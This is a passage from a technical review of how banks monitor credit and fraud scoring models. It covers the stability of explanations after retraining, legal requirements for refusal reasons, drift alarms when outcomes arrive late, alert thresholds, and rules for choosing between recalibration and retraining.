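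Cosine similarity is 1 when all inputs keep the same relative importance, and it ranged from 0.991 to 0.998. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of input pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. It ranged from 0.758 to 0.912, which would fit a model with 14 inputs in which between 4 and 11 of the 91 pairs reversed order. Jaccard similarity divides the number of inputs in both years' top tens by the number in at least one of them. It ranged from 0.818 to 1, so at most one of the top ten inputs changed from one year to the next. An alarm set to go off below 0.9 would have gone off at least once with Kendall's correlation and with Jaccard similarity, but never with cosine similarity.

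Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest inputs, while Kendall's measure counts every pair of inputs equally. In Shivogo's final year, the importance figures were 0.055 for loan amount, 0.034 for debt-to-income ratio and 0.023 for credit score. Suppose the model also has five minor inputs with importance figures from 0.006 down to 0.002. If the minor inputs reverse their order, cosine similarity is still 0.996 but Kendall's measure falls to 0.29. If debt-to-income ratio and credit score swap places instead, cosine similarity falls to 0.975 and Kendall's measure only to 0.93. The swap is probably the more important change for a lender that has to state its main reasons, but it lowers Kendall's measure much less than the reversal does.

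Shivogo interprets the lower rank correlations as a loss of stability. But both the model and the applicants changed from year to year, and he does not report how much the rankings would vary if he retrained the model on equivalent data. He proposes stabilising the explanations by updating the reference data or by using a second model to adjust attributions towards earlier patterns. Either method can make explanations look more stable without making the credit model more consistent, and the second could hide a real change in how the credit model scores applicants.

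Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, reports the opposite combination, in which inputs drift but explanations hardly change. He trained a boosted-tree model on Lending Club loans issued from 2007 to 2016 and did not retrain it. The full dataset has 1,345,310 loans and 18 inputs. In 2018, the population stability index for the share of available credit in use reached 0.33 relative to the training years, high enough to prompt a rebuild under the usual bands. The model's AUROC was 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. The attribution rankings for those two years had a correlation of 0.996, which with 18 inputs means that only two pairs of neighbouring inputs swapped places.

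The stability index compares 2018 with the training years, while the ranking compares 2018 with 2017, so the two comparisons don't match exactly. Still, the index for credit use was only 0.10 in 2017, so much of the shift happened between 2017 and 2018, when the rankings barely changed. Tiwari also kept only loans that borrowers had repaid or the lender had written off. Many loans issued in 2018 were probably still running, so the 2018 group may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

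A stable ranking is also weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate. The default rate in Tiwari's data fell from 23 per cent in 2017 to 16 per cent in 2018, which might have made recalibration necessary, yet the ranking stayed almost the same.

The three studies differ in their data, models and measures, and none compares a frozen model with a retrained one on the same loans. They therefore don't establish that retraining changes a model's reasons and freezing it preserves them, though that would fit the mechanism. All three also report importance across many applicants, which can hide changes for individuals, as the averages behind Amazon's score can.

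### What applicants and reviewers lose

A refused applicant may act on the reason she receives. Meyer and colleagues give the example of someone who raises her income after a refusal, then finds that an updated model bases its decision mainly on her credit score.

In the worked example, suppose the bank refuses the applicant under version A and tells her that her income is too low. She finds a better-paid job, which raises her income by one standard deviation. If the bank still uses A, her risk falls from 10 to 8 per cent and it accepts her. If it has switched to B and her new employer pays into an account elsewhere, her deposits don't change, her risk stays at 9.8 per cent and the bank refuses her again. If her wages had gone into the same account as before, her deposits would have risen and B would also have accepted her. The old advice still works after an update only if following it changes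 the inputs that the new version uses.

Loan officers also learn from a model's reasons. If "low income" often turned out to mean a missing payslip, they may have learned to ask for one. That habit becomes useless when the model starts to rely on deposits. Clinicians can similarly lose their understanding of a model after an update.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary set the standard for these explanations. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor." The law firm Venable (2023) reports that the CFPB also applied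 the requirement to existing accounts, for example when a lender closes one customer's account.

The standard requires reasons to be accurate but doesn't require them to stay the same. When the bank replaces A with B, the correct reason for refusing this applicant changes from income to deposits, and a letter that still lists income is false. The CFPB has also warned lenders against ticking a reason on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons is the real one.

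The reasons also depend on the type of Shapley value used. Observational values, which fill in unknown inputs from similar cases, would assign about 1.4 points to deposits under version A, although A does not use deposits. They would also reduce income to 1.6 points and make card use the main reason. Interventional values, which assign nothing to an unused input, seem to fit the legal wording better.

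An earlier CFPB circular said that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The agency withdrew 66 other documents at the same time, but NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the agency did not dispute their content or conclusions. Such documents never had the force of law, as the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025).

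The withdrawal therefore did not remove lenders' duty to give accurate reasons, though it left them with less official guidance on complex models. In January 2026, the CFPB and the Department of Justice withdrew another statement about the Act, but the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) concerns applicants' immigration status, not the reasons for refusals.

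### Better reasons and random ones

A model's new reasons may be better than its old ones. If rising interest rates make debt a stronger sign of default, a retrained model should give debt more weight, and an alarm that discouraged this change would make the model worse. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes checking explanations over time for sudden changes, contradictions and erratic fluctuations, but even a sudden change may be justified if conditions have changed suddenly.

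Recent outcomes can help the bank judge whether the new model's reasons correct an error in the old model. If the old model has lately underestimated the risk of indebted borrowers, the new model's extra weight on debt corrects that error. But if the main reason changes from income to deposits and the old model's errors are unrelated to either, the bank has no evidence that the new reason is better.

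Many changes will have no such justification, because attributions can change by chance. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) traces conflicting explanations from equally accurate models to instability in the training sample and randomness in the training algorithm. A bank should therefore measure how much attributions change when it retrains a model and nothing else has changed, before it sets an alarm.

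To measure how often retraining alone changes applicants' main reasons, a lender needs a stored set of applicants, fixed reference data and one way of computing attributions. It should first compute the current model's explanations twice to see how much the explanation method varies on its own. It can then retrain the model, say 20 times, on random resamples of the original training data, using a different seed each time. For each retrained model, it records how many stored applicants get a different main reason than under the current model.

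If the main reason changes for 12 to 21 per cent of applicants across the 20 refits, but for 35 per cent under a candidate trained on new data, the bank has good evidence that the difference is not due to chance alone. If nothing has really changed, a candidate has roughly a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20 refits. Changing only the seed would understate the variation expected by chance, because an ordinary update also uses different cases. The refits should also resemble the planned update, because a candidate that shares most of its training data with the current model should differ from it less.

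A candidate model that changes the main reason for 18 per cent of applicants would not set off this alarm, but the change still matters to those applicants, even if it comes only from a different random seed. The noise floor helps the bank decide whether a change is evidence of drift, but not whether the change is acceptable. The bank therefore needs a separate limit on how many applicants may get a new main reason, whatever the cause.

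The bank can also reduce the noise by averaging the predictions of many models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* distinguishes this from averaging the models' importance scores. The two generally give different results when importance is based on a non-linear measure of error. For Shapley values of predictions, they agree as long as the reference data stay fixed. For example, averaging A and B gives 1.5 points for income and 1.4 for deposits, as in C. The bank must then use the averaged model to make its decisions, because if it decides with A but reports explanations from the average, it will cite deposits as a reason even though A does not use them.

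### Comparing two versions before release

The noise floor says how much change to expect, but an auditor also needs to see which inputs a new version uses differently. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose explaining the same cases with both versions and subtracting one set of attributions from the other:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

For the refused applicant, replacing A with B changes income's contribution to her predicted risk by −3.0 points, that of deposits by +2.8 and that of card use by zero. These changes add up to −0.2 points, which is the change in her predicted risk. Ignoring signs, they total 5.8 points, so the reasons for the prediction change much more than the prediction itself.

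Delta-Audit uses several measures to find such patterns. One is the correlation, across cases, between the total size of the attribution changes and the size of the change in output. A value near 1 means the attributions change most in the cases where the predictions change most. In the switch from A to B, the correlation would be close to zero, because the attributions change most for people with very high or very low earnings, while the predictions change most for people whose income and deposits disagree.

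Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if this correlation is below 0.2 and the attribution changes are medium or large, or if a separate measure of how far importance has moved between inputs exceeds 0.15. They would let an update proceed after a short human check if the correlation is above 0.6 and accuracy improves. The switch from A to B would count as risky, which seems right because it changes what the bank must tell applicants without improving accuracy.

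They tested the method on 45 pairs of models, across five model types and three small standard datasets. None involved credit, and the pairs differed in settings such as tree depth, not in their training data. Purely technical changes often left the attributions identical, as they should. But for gradient boosting, which Shivogo and Tiwari used, the correlation averaged only 0.17. A bank that adopted the suggested limit might therefore flag many routine updates.

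The test also lacks a noise floor, meaning a measure of how much ordinary retraining changes the attributions. Hemmat and Fatemi compared identical runs and found changes near zero, but they fixed the random seed, so this check shows only that the code works.

Hemmat and Fatemi compute attributions by replacing one input at a time with a typical value and recording the change in output. Unlike Shapley values, these attributions need not add up to the prediction when inputs interact. For random forests, the sum of the attribution changes differed from the actual change in output by 29.6 on average, compared with an average total attribution change of 36.2. Hemmat and Fatemi advise checking such cases with an additive method. A bank that already computes Shapley values could use the changes in those instead.

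If the audit flags an update, they recommend inspecting the inputs whose attributions changed most, and rolling back or constraining the model if its new reliance on them looks spurious. If the bank has trained several candidate models whose accuracy differs by no more than sampling error, it may be easier to deploy the one that changes the main reason for the fewest applicants, unless recent outcomes support the new reasons.

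## Fraud and credit alarms when outcomes arrive late

Recent outcomes can help a bank judge whether a retrained model's new reasons are better than the old ones, but the latest outcomes it has may be a year or more old. A bank often learns of a card fraud only when the customer disputes the payment and gets the money back (a chargeback). Outcomes typically take 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer lending. Until they arrive, reviewers must rely on proxies, measurements that don't need outcomes, such as shifts in the inputs or scores.

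Some outcomes never arrive. If the bank blocks a payment, the customer has nothing to dispute, so there will be no chargeback to show whether the payment was fraudulent.

### A score for ageing evidence

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, proposes scoring the bank's evidence about its model instead of only testing for drift. The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1. Completeness (C) is the share of recent decisions with confirmed outcomes. Freshness (F) falls as the latest outcomes get older. Reliability (R) is the model's F1 score, and representativeness (P) is how closely current data resemble the reference data. For fraud detection, Solozobov combines them as

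S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

where A is a gate that equals 1 while completeness and reliability stay above set minimums, and shrinks in proportion when either falls below. The gate prevents fresh, representative data from making up for missing outcomes. A score of at least 0.8 counts as sufficient, a score between 0.5 and 0.8 as degraded, and anything lower as insufficient. Solozobov leaves it to each organisation to decide what to do at each level.

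Solozobov tested the score on 590,540 online payments from a public fraud dataset covering 182 days. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. Freshness (F) is e^(−0.02t), where t is the age of the outcomes in days, so it halves about every 35 days. After 30 days, C was 0.88, F 0.549, R 0.178 and P 0.650, which gives a score of 0.52. After 150 days the score was 0.17, although he had not added any drift. Most of the fall occurred because the outcomes were older and a growing share of decisions had no outcome.

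He suggests, as a hypothesis, that organisations should check real outcomes at least every 30 days instead of waiting 120 to 180 days for a full set. That interval depends heavily on his settings. If the other three parts were perfect, the score would be 0.7 + 0.3F, which takes 55 days to fall below 0.8 and never falls below 0.7. His simulation starts from a model with an F1 of 0.133, so its score is about 0.66 on the first day, before any outcome has aged. A bank can still use his basic idea of recording how old its evidence is and setting a limit, without adopting these numbers.

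### Drift that the proxies missed

The bank can measure completeness and freshness directly from its records, but current reliability depends on outcomes it doesn't have yet. Solozobov lists seven kinds of proxy that could help to estimate reliability before those outcomes arrive.

| Proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | PSI of the fraud scores | Scores can stay stable while fraud changes |
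| Inputs | PSI of payment amounts | Many shifts are harmless |
| Model uncertainty | More scores close to the cut-off | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Disagreement between models | A second model starts to give different answers | Both can fail in the same way |
| Operations | More complaints or manual reviews | Slow, and new policies or staffing also affect it |
| Early outcomes | Frauds that customers report within days | Early reports may not be typical |
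| Substitute labels | Alerts from card networks | Approximate, and fraudsters can learn to avoid them |

He tested only the first three. The proxies detected the drift in all five windows when he added noise to three inputs, whether or not he also changed the outcomes, but in none when he changed only the outcomes. In that case, the score based on actual outcomes had fallen to 0.008 by the last window, while the proxy score was 0.294, the same as it would have been without drift. The proxy score could not respond to the change because these proxies, like attributions from a frozen model, do not use outcomes.

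The perfect detection rate for the other two kinds of drift overstates how well a bank could detect them. Solozobov counted drift as detected if the proxy score was more than 0.05 lower than for the same window without the added drift, and a bank has no drift-free copy of its data for comparison. A bank watching only the three levels of the score would have seen the level change in two of the five windows with the noise, and in one of the five with the combined drift. The noise was much clearer in the stability index for the inputs, which was at most 0.23 without the noise and between 12.9 and 15.1 with it. Combining the proxies with the age of the outcomes hid a signal that an ordinary input monitor would have caught in every window.

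Solozobov repeated the experiment on 1.37 million Lending Club loans in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). He trained a model on loans from 2008 and combined four proxy alarms into a severity score. Even with no artificial drift added, the score reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until 2018. All four alarms were on from 2012, so adding drift could not raise the score further. He calls this a stress test, since few lenders would use the same model and reference data for a decade. The results do not include the model's accuracy in those years, so they cannot show whether eight years of critical alerts were justified.

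### Fresh outcomes from random audits

A bank can shorten the wait for outcomes by investigating a random sample of payments, including some that the model would approve or block automatically. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses such audits to decide which payments a model may handle without human review.

Suppose the bank wants to approve low-scoring payments automatically if no more than 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of n payments would contain no fraud with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. The bank therefore needs to audit 299 payments and find no fraud to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than 1 per cent.

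Audit results also go out of date. If the audits are two months old on average, and the bank assumes that the fraud rate could have risen by 0.2 percentage points a month, it must show that the earlier rate was below 0.6 per cent, which takes 498 clean audits. Deng's full method needs even larger samples because it allows for checking many possible cut-offs on many dates.

The bank has to choose the allowance of 0.2 points before it sees the audit results. Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable, because whatever data the bank has so far, its current automatic decisions could all be right or all be wrong. Auditing more old payments cannot rule out either possibility unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change.

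Audits also use up the analysts' time that automation is meant to save. In a simulation that made no allowance for change, run on the fraud data that Solozobov used first, Deng's method automated 84.4 per cent of payments, but analysts still had to review the equivalent of 24.1 per cent. Most of these reviews were of the 15.6 per cent of payments that were not automated, and the rest were audits of automated decisions.

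Random audits suit fraud better than credit because an investigator can phone a cardholder and ask whether she made a payment, while a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower defaults. The lender can look at early missed payments, but these are another proxy for default.

### A fraud monitor based on the kind of error

Even when outcomes are available, total losses may not show a change in who bears them. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) demonstrate this in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* with a synthetic fraud model that starts to treat one group of customers as riskier after retraining. They describe the example as an illustration and have not validated their monitor on production data.

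They set the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and the cost of declining an honest payment at 0.1. The model therefore declines a payment when its estimated fraud probability exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. For each wrong decision, the monitor records the loss and the gap between the predicted and actual net cost of declining the payment. It then calculates

ρ = total loss / total gap

Suppose the model declines an honest payment with an estimated fraud probability of 10 per cent. The predicted net cost of declining is 0.1 − 1.1 × 0.10 = −0.01, but the actual cost is 0.1. The loss is 0.1 and the gap between predicted and actual cost is 0.11, a ratio of 0.91. If the estimate had been 40 per cent, the loss would still be 0.1 but the gap would be 0.44, a ratio of 0.23. ρ therefore falls when the model gives high fraud probabilities to more of the honest payments it declines, even if the number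 of false declines stays the same.

The simulation runs for 500 batches of 1,000 payments, of which about 4 per cent are fraudulent. At t = 300, the retrained model begins to use membership of a group that makes up 30 per cent of customers and has no more fraud than the rest. Group membership stands in for a legally protected characteristic. The bank adjusts the cut-off to keep its overall decline rate at about 12 per cent. The decline rate for honest payments rises from 11 to 25 per cent in that group and falls from 11 to 5 per cent among other customers.

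The monitor pools the latest 20 batches (W = 20) and raises an alarm when ρ falls more than k = 3 standard deviations below its earlier average. That average was 0.769, which put the threshold at 0.751, and the alarm came 13 batches after the drift began. Aldridge and Krawciw also applied the rule to the decline rate, fraud losses and total loss, but none of these triggered an alarm. The case resembles that of the credit models whose explanations changed while their accuracy held, except that here the harm falls on an identifiable group. After an alarm, a reviewer can find that group by calculating ρ for different groups.

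But the simulation gives the monitor the true outcome of every payment, including the declined ones. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that a real monitor would have to wait for chargebacks, so with daily batches and a 60-day wait, a 13-day delay becomes 73 days. The bank would also have to audit a random sample of declined payments to detect the errors this drift causes, because declined payments never produce chargebacks. Since the fault came from retraining, comparing the old and new versions of the model could catch it before release.

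### Choosing the threshold

In Aldridge and Krawciw's second simulation, a trading model adjusts the size of its trades to their cost. At t = 300, it starts to react to costs six times as strongly. The monitor estimates regret, which is the expected loss if the model had to act on the average cost instead of the actual one. Regret rises as the model relies more on costs, and here its theoretical value goes from 0.10 to 0.53.

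With W = 20 and k = 4, the monitor detected the change after 7 periods when it could rerun the model's decision rule with different costs. A version that used only the recorded costs and trades took 55 periods. A bank that buys a model should therefore try to get the right to rerun it on test inputs, which does not require the vendor to reveal the model's weights.

Aldridge and Krawciw chose k = 3 for fraud because a missed drift could mean unlawful discrimination. They chose k = 4 for trading because a false alarm leads to a costly review and a delay carries less regulatory risk. They ran each setting 30 times. The table shows the results for the same window and size of drift, using the faster trading monitor.

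| k | Fraud drifts detected | Average delay, fraud | False-alarm rate, fraud | Average delay, trading | False-alarm rate, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 17.9 batches | 0.43% | 4.3 periods | 2.33% |
| 4 | 100% | 35.1 batches | 0.00% | 5.5 periods | 0.97% |
| 5 | 80% | 82.7 batches | 0.00% | 8.3 periods | 0.27% |

These results support the choice. Raising k from 3 to 4 nearly doubles the delay for fraud, where false alarms were already rare. For trading, the same change adds about one period of delay and prevents more than half of the false alarms.

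A bank should also decide the smallest drift it must detect. In the fraud simulation, the drift has strength θ = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of fraud that the model assigns to the affected group by e^1.2, or 3.3, relative to everyone else. A weaker drift of θ = 0.8 still multiplies the group's relative odds by 2.2, enough to matter to its members. The monitor detected 83 per cent of these weaker cases at k = 3, after an average of 65 batches, and 43 per cent at k = 4. Lengthening the window to 30 batches raised detection at k = 3 to 93 per cent, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.43 to 0.77 per cent.

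The table also shows why an organisation needs a pilot period, in which it runs the alarm without acting on it. If the statistics followed a normal distribution with a known average and spread, k = 3 would produce a false alarm in only 0.13 per cent of periods. The actual rates were 0.43 and 2.33 per cent. One likely reason is that the researchers estimated the average and spread from 180 overlapping windows, which contain about as much information as nine separate ones. They measured false alarms on 100 later batches that they had not used to set the threshold, and a bank should do the same with its pilot data.

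A threshold that works on one population may also fail on another. *KAISEN* (2026) reports that, in tests, a clinical drift monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In a smaller test, a higher threshold eliminated false alarms but increased the average delay to 5.25 monitoring windows, during which the degraded model would have kept scoring patients.

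### Repeated tests and very large samples

If a bank tests 100 stable inputs every day at the 5 per cent level, it will average five false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, only about two days a year will have none.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which sets the threshold for each input at 0.05 per cent. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent a day, so the bank would still have false alarms on about 18 days a year. To keep the risk at 5 per cent over a whole year of daily tests, the bank would need a threshold of about 0.00014 per cent for each test, and would miss many smaller shifts.

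Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors over 30 simulated days without drift. An alarm based on the population stability index went off on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two when there were 200. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. False alarms were already below one day in 30 without the correction, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much it helps.

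Another approach, used by Deng, is to give each successive check a smaller share of the permitted error, so that the total never exceeds the limit, however long monitoring continues. The first check gets 61 per cent of the permitted error, the second 15 per cent and the 24th only 0.1 per cent. A bank using this schedule would need much stronger evidence to rely on automation in its second year than in its first month.

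Solozobov suggests that future versions of his score use a method based on betting. The analyst imagines starting with £1 and betting against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5 per cent, so the analyst can check every day and raise an alarm at £20 without correcting for the repeated checks. Fair odds are hard to find for a score made of several different measurements, and Solozobov has not yet found them.

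With very large samples, statistical tests flag shifts too small to matter, and correcting for repeated tests does not solve this. For two equal samples of n cases, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects stability at the 5 per cent level when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). This threshold is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each sample, but only about 0.2 with a million. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) reports that every such test on its sales models was highly significant and none was operationally meaningful. The bank therefore also needs to set the smallest shift that matters, such as the five-percentage-point tolerance discussed earlier.

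### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. The evidence for this comes mainly from hospitals, not from teams that monitor models. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) reports that the share of patient-monitor alerts requiring no action is often above 70 per cent, and cites studies linking large numbers of alarms to slower responses, more overrides and less trust. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that staff override 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, and that 86 to 99 per cent of alerts from clinical monitoring systems are false.

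Overriding an alert is the right decision when the alert is false. These figures also concern nurses and doctors with patients in front of them, while a bank's model reviewers usually have more time. But false alarms can easily outnumber real ones at a bank too. If a bank monitors 50 fraud models daily, each with the 0.43 per cent false-alarm rate from the simulation, it will get about 78 false alerts a year. If five models really drift and each causes one alert, only 6 per cent of alerts are real.

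Ranking alerts by strength can help. In the hospital experiment in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, about 25 per cent of the weaker alerts were correct, compared with 66 per cent of the stronger ones. A bank could put weak alerts in a weekly report and require an immediate response only to strong ones. Solozobov warns that alerts without instructions cause fatigue, and proposes a graded response that starts with more manual reviews and can escalate to a stricter approval policy, a committee review or a full rollback.

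### Scheduled reviews

Because proxies miss pure concept drift, the bank also needs to check outcomes on fixed dates, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If it checks every quarter and drift is equally likely to begin on any day, the average wait from the start of drift to the next check is about 45 days, plus the time needed to establish the outcomes.

The review must cover enough cases to detect a change reliably. Suppose the fraud rate among automatically approved payments has been 1 per cent, and the bank audits 500 of them each quarter. It expects about five frauds and decides to investigate if it finds at least ten. If the fraud rate stays at 1 per cent, the audit will reach that limit about 3 per cent of the time. If the rate doubles to 2 per cent, the audit will detect the change only 54 per cent of the time. With 2,000 audits and a limit of 29 frauds, the false-alarm rate is about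 the same, but the chance of detecting the doubling rises to about 97 per cent.

If a software update corrupts an input the day after a scheduled review, the next review may be three months away, but an input alarm may catch the fault within hours. The bank can also use its reviews to maintain the alarms. If an alarm has been on continuously, as in the Lending Club experiment, the bank can use confirmed outcomes to decide whether to update the reference data or change the model. It should not update the reference data just to silence the alarm, because that would make a degraded model look normal. If the outcomes show that the model has become less accurate, the reviewer can also use them to choose between recalibration and retraining. A proxy alarm alone doesn't provide enough information to make that choice.

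## A rule for choosing between recalibration and retraining

A bank that recalibrates a model that needed retraining keeps misjudging some of its borrowers. If it retrains when recalibration would have been enough, it pays for another round of checks and may give applicants new reasons for the same decisions. AUROC alone is not enough to choose between them, because a model can rank borrowers as well as before while its probabilities are badly wrong.

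### How probabilities go wrong while the ranking holds

Any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, however far the scores are from the real default rates. Label shift produces this kind of distortion. Suppose the default rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The overall odds of default go from 1/9 to 1/4, so they are 2.25 times as high, and under label shift the same factor applies to every borrower:

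correct odds = old odds × 2.25

A borrower with a score of 0.10 has odds of 1/9, which become 1/4, a probability of 0.20. A borrower with a score of 0.30 has odds of 3/7, which become 27/28, a probability of about 0.49. The second borrower is still riskier, so the ranking stays the same, but a lender that prices loans on the old scores charges the first borrower for half of her real risk.

A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* shows the same pattern. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, updating did not change how well models ranked patients, but without updates, their predicted probabilities became less accurate at each check. When the event rate stayed constant and no correction was needed, updating made calibration slightly worse.

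Multiplying all the odds by 2.25 is right only if the old probabilities were accurate and the files of defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Suppose instead that a model gives everyone a risk of 10 per cent, which is correct until interest rates rise. Half the borrowers have variable-rate debts, and their default rate rises to 30 per cent, while the rate for the other half stays at 10 per cent. The overall rate is again 20 per cent, and the correction gives everyone a score of 20 per cent. The corrected model passes a calibration check, because 20 per cent of the people with that score do default, but the bank now undercharges half of its borrowers and overcharges the rest. Retraining the model to use whether a borrower has variable-rate debts would raise AUROC from 0.5 to 0.66. Recalibration would leave it at 0.5, because everyone would still have the same score.

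### Recalibrating from fresh outcomes

With recent outcomes, a bank can estimate the correction instead of assuming label shift. The usual method is a logistic regression with the old score as its only input:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a raises or lowers every score, and the slope b spreads the scores out or draws them together. In the first example above, a is ln 2.25, or 0.81, and b is 1.

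*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon, 2023) describes a model that needed a new slope. An online calculator with about 3,000 users a month estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF, using models fitted to treatments from 1999 to 2008. Among 91,035 women who started treatment between 2010 and 2016, the model for couples who have not yet begun treatment was almost exactly right on average, with 1.01 observed births for each one predicted. But its calibration slope was 0.74, so its low predictions were too low and its high ones too high. Changing only the intercept would have made almost no difference, because the average was already right, whereas applying the slope of 0.74 with an intercept of zero would change a prediction of 0.10 to 0.16 and one of 0.80 to 0.74.

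Retraining needs more data than recalibration because it estimates far more quantities. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using only the latest quarter's patients, about 456 people of whom 60 died. Refitting the model requires estimating 15 numbers, compared with one for recalibrating the intercept.

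| Strategy | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Refit on one quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.76 | 0.113 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Refitting on one quarter's patients worsened the ranking and made the predictions far too extreme, while refitting on eight quarters only matched recalibration.

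Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a closed testing procedure, which uses a series of significance tests to select no update, recalibration or refitting. With one quarter of data, it selected refitting five times in 24 quarters and did worse than simple recalibration. Such tests can also select refitting when it gains little. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the procedure selected refitting, although recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158 and refitting lowered it only slightly further, to 0.157.

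### Drift-Triggered Reliability Control

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) proposes Drift-Triggered Reliability Control (DTRC), a rule for credit models that combines a drift score with two measures of performance.

The drift score compares this year's loans with recent history, typically the last three years. For each numeric input, the analyst computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For each categorical input, she computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the categories have the same shares in both periods. The score D gives equal weight to the two averages:

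D = 0.5 × average KS + 0.5 × average JSD

Two thresholds divide D into low, moderate and severe drift. The bank also raises a calibration alarm if the expected calibration error reaches a set level, and a ranking alarm if AUROC falls to a set level. The rule then prescribes an action for the following year.

| Drift | Neither alarm | Calibration alarm only | Ranking alarm only | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
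| Low | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Do nothing | Recalibrate | Do nothing | Recalibrate |
| Severe | Retrain | Retrain, then recalibrate | Retrain, then recalibrate | Retrain, then recalibrate |

The reasoning is that moderate drift mostly distorts probabilities, while severe drift may also damage the ranking. But the top row is a serious weakness, because D stays low if only the relation between inputs and defaults changes. The rule then does nothing, even if both alarms are on and the bank has the outcomes to prove that its model is failing. Label shift often moves the inputs only slightly, so the rule may also miss the problem that recalibration solves best. With moderate drift and a poor ranking, the rule either does nothing or recalibrates, which cannot improve the ranking. Severe drift leads to retraining even if the model is working well, although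 Rahman and Tabassum write that the alarms prevent unnecessary updates.

When outcomes are available, a rule can trigger updates without a drift score. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that the researchers updated whenever a calibration error measured on the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods gave similar AUROCs, and adjusting the intercept alone worked almost as well as adjusting both the intercept and the slope.

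### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum tested DTRC on 1.35 million Lending Club loans with ten inputs. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 and compared four policies from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration used isotonic regression, which maps the scores through the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Yearly retraining used loans from the previous three years.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
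|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| DTRC | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

With one retraining and two recalibrations, DTRC achieved about 60 per cent of the AUROC improvement from yearly retraining. It did little for calibration, which yearly recalibration improved more while using fewer resources.

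Rahman and Tabassum put more weight on volatility, the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error. They argue that sudden changes force a lender to seek new approval for its cut-offs. But the measure penalises an improvement as much as a decline, and a model that was equally bad every year would have a perfect score of zero. Volatility also affected their choice of thresholds. They preferred a version of DTRC with two recalibrations because its volatility was lower, although a version with one had the same AUROC and a lower calibration error (0.026 instead of 0.032).

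Yearly retraining was steadier than DTRC when only changes for the worse were counted (0.0138 compared with 0.0166). The 95 per cent intervals for overall volatility also overlap almost completely. The method used to calculate them is doubtful because volatility depends on the order of the years, but the method draws years at random and can place 2017 straight after 2010. The frozen model's volatility of 0.0321 lies below its interval, which starts at 0.033.

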